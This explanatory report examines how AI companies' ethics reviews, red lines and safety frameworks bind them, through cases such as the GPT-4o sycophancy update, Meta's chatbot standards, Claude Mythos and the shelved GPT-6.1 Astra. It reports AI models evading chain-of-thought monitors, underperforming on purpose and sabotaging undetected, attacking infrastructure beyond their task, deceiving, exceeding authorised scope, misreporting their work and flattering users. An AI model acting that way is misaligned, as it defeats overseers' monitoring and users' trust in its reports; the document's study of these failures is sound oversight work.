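# Internal Ethics Review and Published Red Lines at AI Companies: How They Work and Whether They Bind

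## What internal review, red lines and accountability mean

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, build the most capable AI models. Before a company releases a model, its own staff test it and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The companies also publish red lines, which are limits they promise to respect, and documents giving their reasons for a release. Most of this is still voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the *International AI Safety Report*, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. People disagree about whether such rules bind the companies that write them, and there is evidence for both views.

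Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave each side an example within two days in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that on 24 February the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities ran far ahead of safety research. On 26 February its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused the Pentagon's demand to lift two bans on how the military may use Claude. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk and barred its products from Defense Department work. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, although in a parallel case a judge in California had found that the Pentagon acted illegally.

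### The terms

Internal review is a company's own procedure for judging whether a model, product or customer use is acceptable before it goes ahead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes checks throughout a model's life. During research, staff keep the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Once employees start to use it, staff closely monitor its behaviour and test its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intended. OpenAI adds further protections against misuse when it releases the model to customers. A company can also review the customers themselves. Amodei wrote that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party.

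A red line is a limit a company says it will not cross, and the phrase covers two different things. One is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability in a model at which the company says it will add safeguards, withhold release or stop training. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), for example, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Reaching the threshold did not break OpenAI's commitment, which is to have certain safeguards in place if a model has this ability. OpenAI would break it only by going ahead without those safeguards.

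A use ban prohibits using a company's models for a particular purpose, whatever the models' abilities. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerns two such bans, on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons. Amodei explained the surveillance ban by pointing out that US agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that a powerful model could assemble them into a picture of any person's life, automatically and for the whole population. The same model may lawfully help with foreign intelligence, which Anthropic supports. A company measures its own models against a capability threshold, but whether a use ban is kept depends on what customers do, often out of the company's sight.

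A safety framework sets out a company's capability thresholds and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also includes recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, rules for external review and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

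Two further documents deal with particular models. A system card is published with a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noted that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. A risk report is a longer argument, with evidence, that the risk from a company's models is acceptable. It has to reach a conclusion about residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Anthropic published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, on the danger of sabotage by the model itself, and has since committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months. The closest equivalent in older industries is the safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes as a comprehensive, structured argument from evidence. OpenAI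 treats safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

### From ethics principles to safety frameworks

Statements of AI ethics came before any of these documents. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, described how they spread as the public grew angrier at technology companies over disinformation, the harvesting of Facebook users' data and Google's work on drone footage for the Pentagon. Of 36 prominent sets of AI principles that researchers examined, two dated from 2014 and sixteen from 2018, and a 2019 survey counted 84 guidelines worldwide. Microsoft, Google and IBM published principles, such as that AI should treat all people fairly. Microsoft, Google, Facebook and DeepMind had ethics teams or advisory boards. Green objected that the principles were too abstract to guide a decision and that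 the boards had no power to veto a project. Critics called the result ethics washing, meaning the use of ethical language to gain trust or avoid regulation without accepting a real constraint.

The safety frameworks date from 2023 and were more specific. In July, leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the US government. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September, and by late October OpenAI (2023) was developing its Preparedness Framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first version defined levels of capability with matching protections and committed the company to pause if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. An outsider could more easily imagine Anthropic breaking this commitment than breaking a principle that AI should be socially beneficial. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies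 that published or updated a framework in 2025. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such documents, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the new rules.

### Accountability

Writers on companies and governments often use "accountability" to mean little more than openness. Bovens, studying European Union institutions in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Later work, such as *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, divides the relationship into much the same steps.

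In this definition, the actor can be a person or an organisation, here a company or its executives. The forum must be a specific person or body, such as a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office, so a company's explanation to the public at large does not qualify. The duty to explain may come from law or custom, or the actor may impose it on itself, as with a voluntary audit, but an actor free to give any account it likes, or none, has no such duty. The forum must also be able to question both the information and the conduct, and to pass judgement by approving or condemning.

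Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since some count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction separates being answerable from merely handing over information. No sanction has to follow, and the forum doesn't need the power to impose one itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Fines, lawsuits and a ruined reputation all count as consequences. Transparency alone is not enough, because a company can publish a great deal without anyone in particular having to examine it.

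A disclosure by Anthropic shows that a company can explain its lapses without the other parts of accountability in place. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) listed in its policy's version log instances in which it had fallen short of the policy's letter during the first year. It had finished a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area did not establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. The company gave reasons for each lapse, and few firms volunteer this much, so it is fair to say that it met its self-imposed duty to explain. But the log named no outside forum with a right to question the account, and Anthropic itself judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The main consequence was a change to the rules, which included lengthening the interval between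 tests from three months to six.

Anthropic has since added something closer to a forum. Under version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect members of the company's board, can request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. This allows people other than the managers who wrote the report to question and judge it. The consequences are less clear, because the company can still rewrite the policy.

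### Decoupling

Sociologists of organisations use the term "decoupling" for the gap that can open between formal policy and daily practice, an idea that goes back to 1977. Organisations adopt structures such as safety departments and written procedures partly because outsiders expect them and reward organisations that have them with trust and resources. If the structures get in the way of the work, managers keep them visibly in place, leave staff to sort out the work informally, and avoid inspections that would expose the gap. Everyone involved can act in good faith, and the theory assumes they do, which is the main difference between decoupling and a deliberate strategy of ethics washing.

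Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, applied the idea to technology companies and explained it with the example of a school principal who introduces a formal plan to improve teaching but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. An AI company would have the same policy-practice gap if it promised certain tests before every release and its staff skipped them when a launch date approached.

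A less obvious gap, between means and ends, occurs when staff carry out the policy faithfully but it fails to achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this gap has become the more common and more consequential of the two, as pressure for transparency pushes organisations to do what their policies prescribe. AI safety testing looks vulnerable to it, because a company can run every test it promised and still not know whether its model is dangerous. Explaining its February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are not enough to show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

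Bromley and Powell also predicted that organisations with this problem would be perpetually reforming. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. The number of versions is consistent with that prediction, but also with a company trying to keep up with a fast-moving technology.

### Three grades of evidence

Claims that a red line or review body works rest on evidence of three very unequal grades: existence, compliance and effect.

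The twelve frameworks of 2025 are evidence of existence, the grade of evidence that shows a company has a policy. They show that firms are willing to write limits down, but they show very little about what happens afterwards.

Evidence of compliance shows that conduct matches the policy. For example, Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and the company switched them on for relevant models in May 2025. Such evidence often comes from the company itself. It also depends on which version of the policy is used, because a company can close a gap between its conduct and its policy by changing either one. One Anthropic test was three days late under the company's first policy but would have been almost three months early under its second.

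Evidence of effect shows that the company acted differently than it would have without the policy. Most people asking whether a red line binds want to know this, but it is by far the hardest to show because it requires a comparison with something that never happened. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. The claim is plausible, and the people making it were in a position to know. But they also had an interest in making it, and a company that sells to large businesses might have built good classifiers anyway.

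Part of the difficulty is that firms choose their own promises. A company can promise what it already intends to do, then comply perfectly without the promise having changed its behavior. Anthropic acknowledged a version of this temptation, writing that it could have defined its higher safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy and that it preferred commitments that were "difficult but still achievable". Only the company is well placed to judge how difficult they are.

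Outsiders also rarely see the original plan. They can't tell that a review delayed a model by a month unless they know the release date managers had planned before the review, and companies keep those dates secret. Employees could describe the original plans, but they are hard to interview. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

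Even when a delay is public, it may have several causes. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's new caution to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to early signs that Astra might meet the Critical threshold in its safety framework. The framework had an effect if the threshold caused the pause, but it may have contributed nothing on that occasion if the incident would have caused the pause anyway, and even OpenAI's managers may not be sure which is true.

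The doubt is smaller when keeping a promise costs money. Anthropic's refusal in February put a $200 million contract at risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude won't be allowed to engage in mass surveillance*, and a firm that had promised only what suited it would probably have given way. But the refusal is imperfect evidence that the published ban had an effect, because the convictions that led Anthropic's leaders to write the ban could have led them to refuse without one. A dated record of what they meant to do before the ban came up, and of who changed their minds because of it, would be better evidence than the size of the contract.

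## How release decisions pass through internal review

The leading AI companies take a new model through roughly the same steps before they launch it. Staff test the model, compare the results with the company's thresholds and judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Then someone recommends what to do, someone decides, and the company records its reasons. OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of who does each job. GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The other companies differ from OpenAI mostly in who makes the final decision.

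### Testing and thresholds

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the review starts with automated tests that measure stand-ins for a danger, such as whether a model can troubleshoot the laboratory work involved in making a biological weapon. For each test, staff set an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. They test a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best tools available, because an attacker would also try to get the most out of the model. OpenAI still treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

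If the automated scores leave doubt, the company can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. Astra went through both kinds of testing. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

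Other companies divide the testing differently. Google DeepMind's technical reports on its Gemini models describe a group outside the development team that runs its own tests and gives developers only broad findings, so that they can't train the model on the questions. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) begins with a screening test of general ability and moves to a deeper assessment only if the model looks close to the most capable ones.

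At OpenAI, staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for more research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes this decision as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", not one based on scores alone. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. Reviewers could use the same discretion to explain away a high score, but they did not do so with Astra, even though the Critical label required OpenAI to protect the model more heavily during development.

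The advisory group reviews a narrow set of risks. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement abilities, and it counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer framework sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, and it also covers manipulation and loss of control. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it. Under the Preparedness Framework, an update that only made a model more flattering would not have to go to the advisory group.

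### Judging the safeguards

For a model over a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways someone could cause severe harm with the model, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work and the remaining risk. The advisory group also considers what other companies' models already make possible. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions. OpenAI expects it to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

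OpenAI had to consider both that a criminal might use Astra to break into systems and that Astra might break into them without anyone's permission. Something similar to the second had already happened in the Hugging Face incident, when AI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym compromised another organisation's systems. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that test and added decoy targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure when it could not solve the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra attacked them in none. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%.

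OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported less reassuring evidence about its monitors, which read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When staff told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without being caught. OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a model with hidden aims might also behave well in alignment tests, and chain-of-thought monitoring was one of the protections OpenAI had added for this release.

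*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the monitoring's computing overhead at about 20%. It also reported that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the Preparedness Framework in August, while it was still deciding whether Astra met the framework's standards. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company insisted that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

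On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It launched the model two days later, at first limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The company had warned in August that Astra might reach the level, so the finding was no great surprise. But outsiders had only two days before the launch to dispute that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI did not publish the full system card until it released the model.

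### Who advises and who can refuse

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf. Management also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. Management can decide without the group, which OpenAI writes "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

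The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above management and can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to the committee's role. The board and committee have a formal veto, but a release needs only the chief executive's approval to go ahead unless the committee learns of a problem and acts on it.

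OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists a third internal body as the DSB. This is the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI set up jointly with Microsoft. The board's early history suggests that a company can easily bypass such a body. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's prior approval. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it.

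At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer has more power than OpenAI's advisers. GovAI recounted that the first version of the company's policy created the post. Under the May 2025 version, relevant training and release decisions needed the officer's approval, and staff could report possible breaches to the officer anonymously. The chief executive and the officer made the final determination together, then had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. They did not need the trust's consent. Since April 2026 Anthropic has had to brief the trust regularly, which makes it harder for managers to withhold bad news, but the trust's strongest power is still its say over who sits on the board.

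One weakness in Anthropic's arrangement is that the officer is an insider. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over the post in October 2024. He can probably say no to the chief executive more safely than an ordinary employee could, but he also has a large stake in the company's success.

At Google DeepMind, committees of senior staff can refuse to release a model. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) allows the release of a model that has reached a critical capability level only after an appropriate governance body has found the safety case adequate. Its examples of such bodies include the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and a council at Google, the parent company. Because these are only examples, an outsider often can't tell which body approved a particular model. Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president of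 responsibility, have chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which also reviews projects against Google's AI principles.

Microsoft runs two kinds of review. For its most capable models, staff send their assessment and a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, who decide or delegate the decision. A separate process covers sensitive uses, even when the system is fairly simple. A product team must report a project to the Office of Responsible AI if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Reviewers then give the team guidance and requirements for that project, and take difficult cases to a panel of specialists from across the company. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) counted more than 900 submissions since 2019, nearly 300 of them in 2023. These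 figures are good evidence that staff use the process, but little evidence of how often a review stopped a project, since most reviews aim to change a product rather than cancel it.

| Company | Advises | Can refuse a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic (2025 rules) | Internal and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
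| Google DeepMind | Testers outside the development team | Councils of senior staff |
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI, which can also set conditions on sensitive uses | Executive officers or their delegates |

### The written justification

A decision to release a model over a threshold should be documented. OpenAI requires staff to record why the remaining risk is acceptable, along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". These conditions are more useful than the justification for holding the company to account, because they commit it in advance to what would count as being wrong. For Astra, they might include attackers finding a reliable way past its refusals, or its chain of thought becoming too uninformative to monitor.

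OpenAI records the results of its assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report, but it is less clear who gets to read it. Regulators are one audience, because the framework serves as OpenAI's compliance document under Californian and European law. The board's committee can demand whatever it wants to see, and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for the purposes of European law. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits on very sensitive material.

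The public gets less information than internal reviewers do. OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments in system cards or similar documents, and under the Preparedness Framework it also promises to publish its reasoning for the decision, though it may redact this. Neither framework includes a promise to publish the full justification, the conditions under which it would no longer hold, or the advisory group's recommendation when management has overruled it. Similarly, the two announcements about Astra give a good deal of evidence, including some that counts against the model, but they don't name the person who approved the release or any finding that would lead OpenAI to withdraw it.

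OpenAI must revise a Model Report covered by European law if it has reason to think that its justification for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident. It also checks every six months whether its most capable models need a revised report. It can skip the revision if the model's abilities haven't changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. When companies replace their best models every few weeks, many of these justifications will never get a six-month check.

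### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The procedure for catastrophic risks played little part in OpenAI's best-known release mistake. On 25 April 2025 the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote, including bad ideas and angry or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

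OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) explains what happened. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked helpful separately, but together they weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. The automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh the good results against the concerns of a few testers. It released the update, and soon called this the wrong decision.

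Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and had worried more about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, November 2025) reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a channel to discuss the problem. If the newspaper's account is right, the reviewers had identified the fault before launch but lacked the authority to stop the release.

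OpenAI did not name an individual decision-maker in its account. The Safety Advisory Group had no obvious reason to step in, because the harm fell outside the Preparedness Framework. The framework's second version, dated ten days before the update, had removed persuasion from its scope. OpenAI planned to deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour and to keep studying its models' effects on emotional well-being.

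The company changed its process afterwards, promising to add tests for sycophancy, to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to let concerns about deception, reliability or personality block a release even when user trials looked good. In effect, these changes gave the testers' judgement more weight than it had in April. OpenAI also explained the failure more candidly than companies usually do, although only after millions of people had seen the problem.

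### Meta's chatbot standards

Meta's failure was different because the reviewers had approved the harmful behaviour in writing. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info*, which described an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Its examples included romantic or sensual conversation with a child. It also allowed a chatbot to write arguments demeaning people on the basis of race, or to produce false information about a public figure if it acknowledged that this was untrue.

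According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved these standards, as had its chief ethicist. It is hard to call this a gap in the procedure, since the reviewers had the text in front of them. The document did note that the standards didn't necessarily describe ideal or even preferable outputs, so the reviewers may have thought they were only setting the limit of what Meta would tolerate, but that is a weak excuse when one of the examples was about a child.

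Meta had not published any of this. It confirmed that the document was genuine, and after Reuters asked about the passages on children, it removed them. Four sets of internal reviewers had left them in. A spokesman called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which is hard to reconcile with the list of people who had approved them. Later that month, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and would limit teenagers' access to some of its AI characters.

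The case also shows that many approvals don't guarantee a thorough review. Each department may have checked the document only for its own kind of problem, with lawyers looking for liability and engineers for rules they could apply, and assumed that someone else had asked whether the content was decent. This is a guess, because Reuters did not establish how the approvals worked, but it is a familiar way for a long document to get through a large organisation.

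### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic completed Claude Mythos Preview, a model it decided not to sell to the general public. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and in Anthropic's tests it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to a group of large technology and security firms and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before other developers had comparable models.

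Anthropic's system card explained that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, so management was going beyond the policy rather than enforcing a red line. The company also started its review earlier than usual. For the first time, it set aside 24 hours to check a model's alignment before letting employees use an early version widely.

Anthropic published a long system card for Mythos even though most people could not use the model, and the evidence of its cyber abilities was detailed enough for specialists to debate. The company did not publish a record of who had argued for which release option. It later put new cyber safeguards on a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to learn how they performed before offering abilities like those of Mythos more widely.

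The restricted release was also good for Anthropic's business. It gave the company close contact with some of the world's largest companies and a great deal of publicity about how powerful its model was. Still, Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for a time, and its stated reason fits the evidence it released. But no rule had required the restriction, so Anthropic could have lifted it early without breaking one.

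OpenAI faced a similar choice with Astra five months later, and released the model broadly while restricting its most advanced cyber abilities. By then it had stronger safeguards, and others had had some months to fix their software. The two decisions may be consistent, but they suggest that the written frameworks leave companies a lot of discretion, because OpenAI had a formal cyber threshold and released its model, while Anthropic withheld its model without being obliged to.

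### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool. It was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which relayed reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

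Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done. These faults are particularly bad in a model meant to work with less supervision. A user who gives an agent a long task has to trust it not to exceed its instructions, and will often have only the agent's own report to rely on.

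Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the company shelved its newest model because it showed high levels of deception, would go beyond a request without checking back, and "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Under the Preparedness Framework, the formal decision belonged to the chief executive or a delegate.

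The framework sets no deception score above which OpenAI must cancel a model. It lists "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming among the claims that could show a dangerous model to be safe, so the decision is consistent with the framework. By September OpenAI also had what it called a blocking alignment evaluation, which a model must pass before employees can use it internally. Someone still had to decide how much worse than its predecessor a model could be, and the company could have released this one with a warning and heavier monitoring.

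A cancelled model leaves less of a public record than a released one. OpenAI publishes its system cards at launch, so outsiders had to rely on interviews and short statements for the reasons for the cancellation. On the same day, however, OpenAI argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which would put the written argument well before release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, explains the company's fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and where each falls short.

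This is some of the best evidence that internal review can change what a company does, because the press reported what OpenAI had planned, including the launch month. Commercial motives may also have contributed. An agent that misreports its work would annoy paying customers, and OpenAI had less to lose by cancelling because it already had a strong model on the market. The company lost only weeks, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). But even a few weeks matter in this market, and the test results explain the cancellation more directly than any of the commercial motives.

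### Vetoes and triggers

In all four cases, someone inside the company could have refused, and the outcome depended on whether that person shared the reviewers' worry. GPT-4o's testers had doubts but couldn't veto the update, and the people who could have stopped it gave more weight to the user data. At Meta, the departments whose approval was needed gave it. The managers at Anthropic and OpenAI who held back Mythos and GPT-6.1 agreed with the warnings they received. No board or trust is known to have overruled management in any of the four cases, so these cases don't test the most independent vetoes in the system.

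Published capability thresholds didn't decide any of the four cases either. The GPT-4o update and Meta's chatbots caused harms that the thresholds don't measure, and Anthropic restricted Mythos more than its policy required. The GPT-6.1 decision came closest to following a written rule, because OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o update to let deception block a launch. But OpenAI still made a judgement that month about how much deception was too much.

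Judgement lets a company act on risks that its rules don't cover. Nobody writing a framework in 2023 could have listed every way a model might go wrong, and a company that stopped only when a rule compelled it would have released both Mythos and GPT-6.1. The drawback is that outsiders can't rely on judgement. They can check whether a company has kept a rule, but they can't know whether the same managers would make the same choice with a rival about to launch.

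The objection in the second OpenAI case, unlike the first, was backed by test results, and that may matter more than any formal power. In April 2025 the testers had only an impression that something was off, and they were arguing against favourable numbers. By September 2026 the company had tests for the behaviour that worried its researchers, and the new model had scored worse on them than the old one. That made the objection much harder for a manager to dismiss, whoever held the veto.

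## What ethics boards and in-house ethics staff have changed

Most people who have raised ethical objections inside technology companies had no power to refuse a launch and no test results like those that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers have been interviewing these staff since 2019. A few companies have also tried boards of outsiders, whose successes and failures are easier to see.

### Ethics staff without authority

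Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, studied what they call "ethics owners", after the corporate use of "owner" for whoever has to see a project through across departments. They interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and sizeable offices in California, and did fieldwork in the industry. Companies had created most of these jobs under outside pressure, after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data, and wanted the new staff to bring outside criticism into the firm. But the staff had to do this without challenging their colleagues' assumptions that the industry employs the most able people, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market rewards the best products.

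These beliefs limited what ethics owners could propose. Engineers who trusted their own judgement could dismiss a possible harm as technically unrealistic. A hard moral question could turn into a checklist, which let a team feel it had finished with ethics. Being right was also not enough to justify a review that cost money. One research leader said people would skip a review they saw as a roadblock that added nothing, because they didn't have to do it.

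Ethics owners also had trouble learning from each other. Companies talked about their rivals' public disasters but rarely about their own decisions not to launch a product. This makes it harder to judge ethics staff fairly, since outsiders would seldom hear of their biggest successes.

Ali and colleagues studied the day-to-day work of ethics staff. They interviewed 25 people, four of whom worked on machine learning without a focus on ethics, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Most product teams were friendly to the ethics staff, and some were keen to help, but problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money for extra work, such as relabelling a flawed dataset, and teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model.

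Companies judged teams by figures such as revenue or monthly users, so ethics staff had to produce figures too. One intern's job was to find proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose his company more money than restraining it, and he never saw anyone find such proof. His team also had three bosses in three months. Such reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on. A company could also cut the staff, as Twitter did with much of its Ethical AI team in 2022.

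The staff had no rule to rely on, so they used persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence on a team before presenting any results. These methods sometimes worked, but one team might fix a problem that another ignored, depending on who was there.

People who raised concerns took the risk themselves. Companies promoted people for meeting launch dates, not for delaying them. One interviewee had started his company's ethics programme but left because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a product just before launch, and he had no protection if he did. Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black AI ethics researcher whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

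Interviews with 25 volunteers can't show how common these experiences are. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms whether their company had a responsible AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) disputes the common view that product managers are the gatekeepers for ethical decisions. If that is right, ethics staff may spend much of their effort persuading product managers who can't make those decisions.

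The work has since become more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In the earlier studies, a company typically tested a product for bias only because one employee cared about it or the public had complained. From 2023 on, many practitioners described regular procedures and specialist jobs. Some also had documentation work among their performance targets, which partly solves the problem with figures.

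Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft, but they did not simply promote companies' ethics work, since they also reported poor training and uneven support from management. A bigger weakness is that 106 of the studies they reviewed used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The studies are good evidence that companies have more procedures than before, but they can't show that fewer harmful products reached the public.

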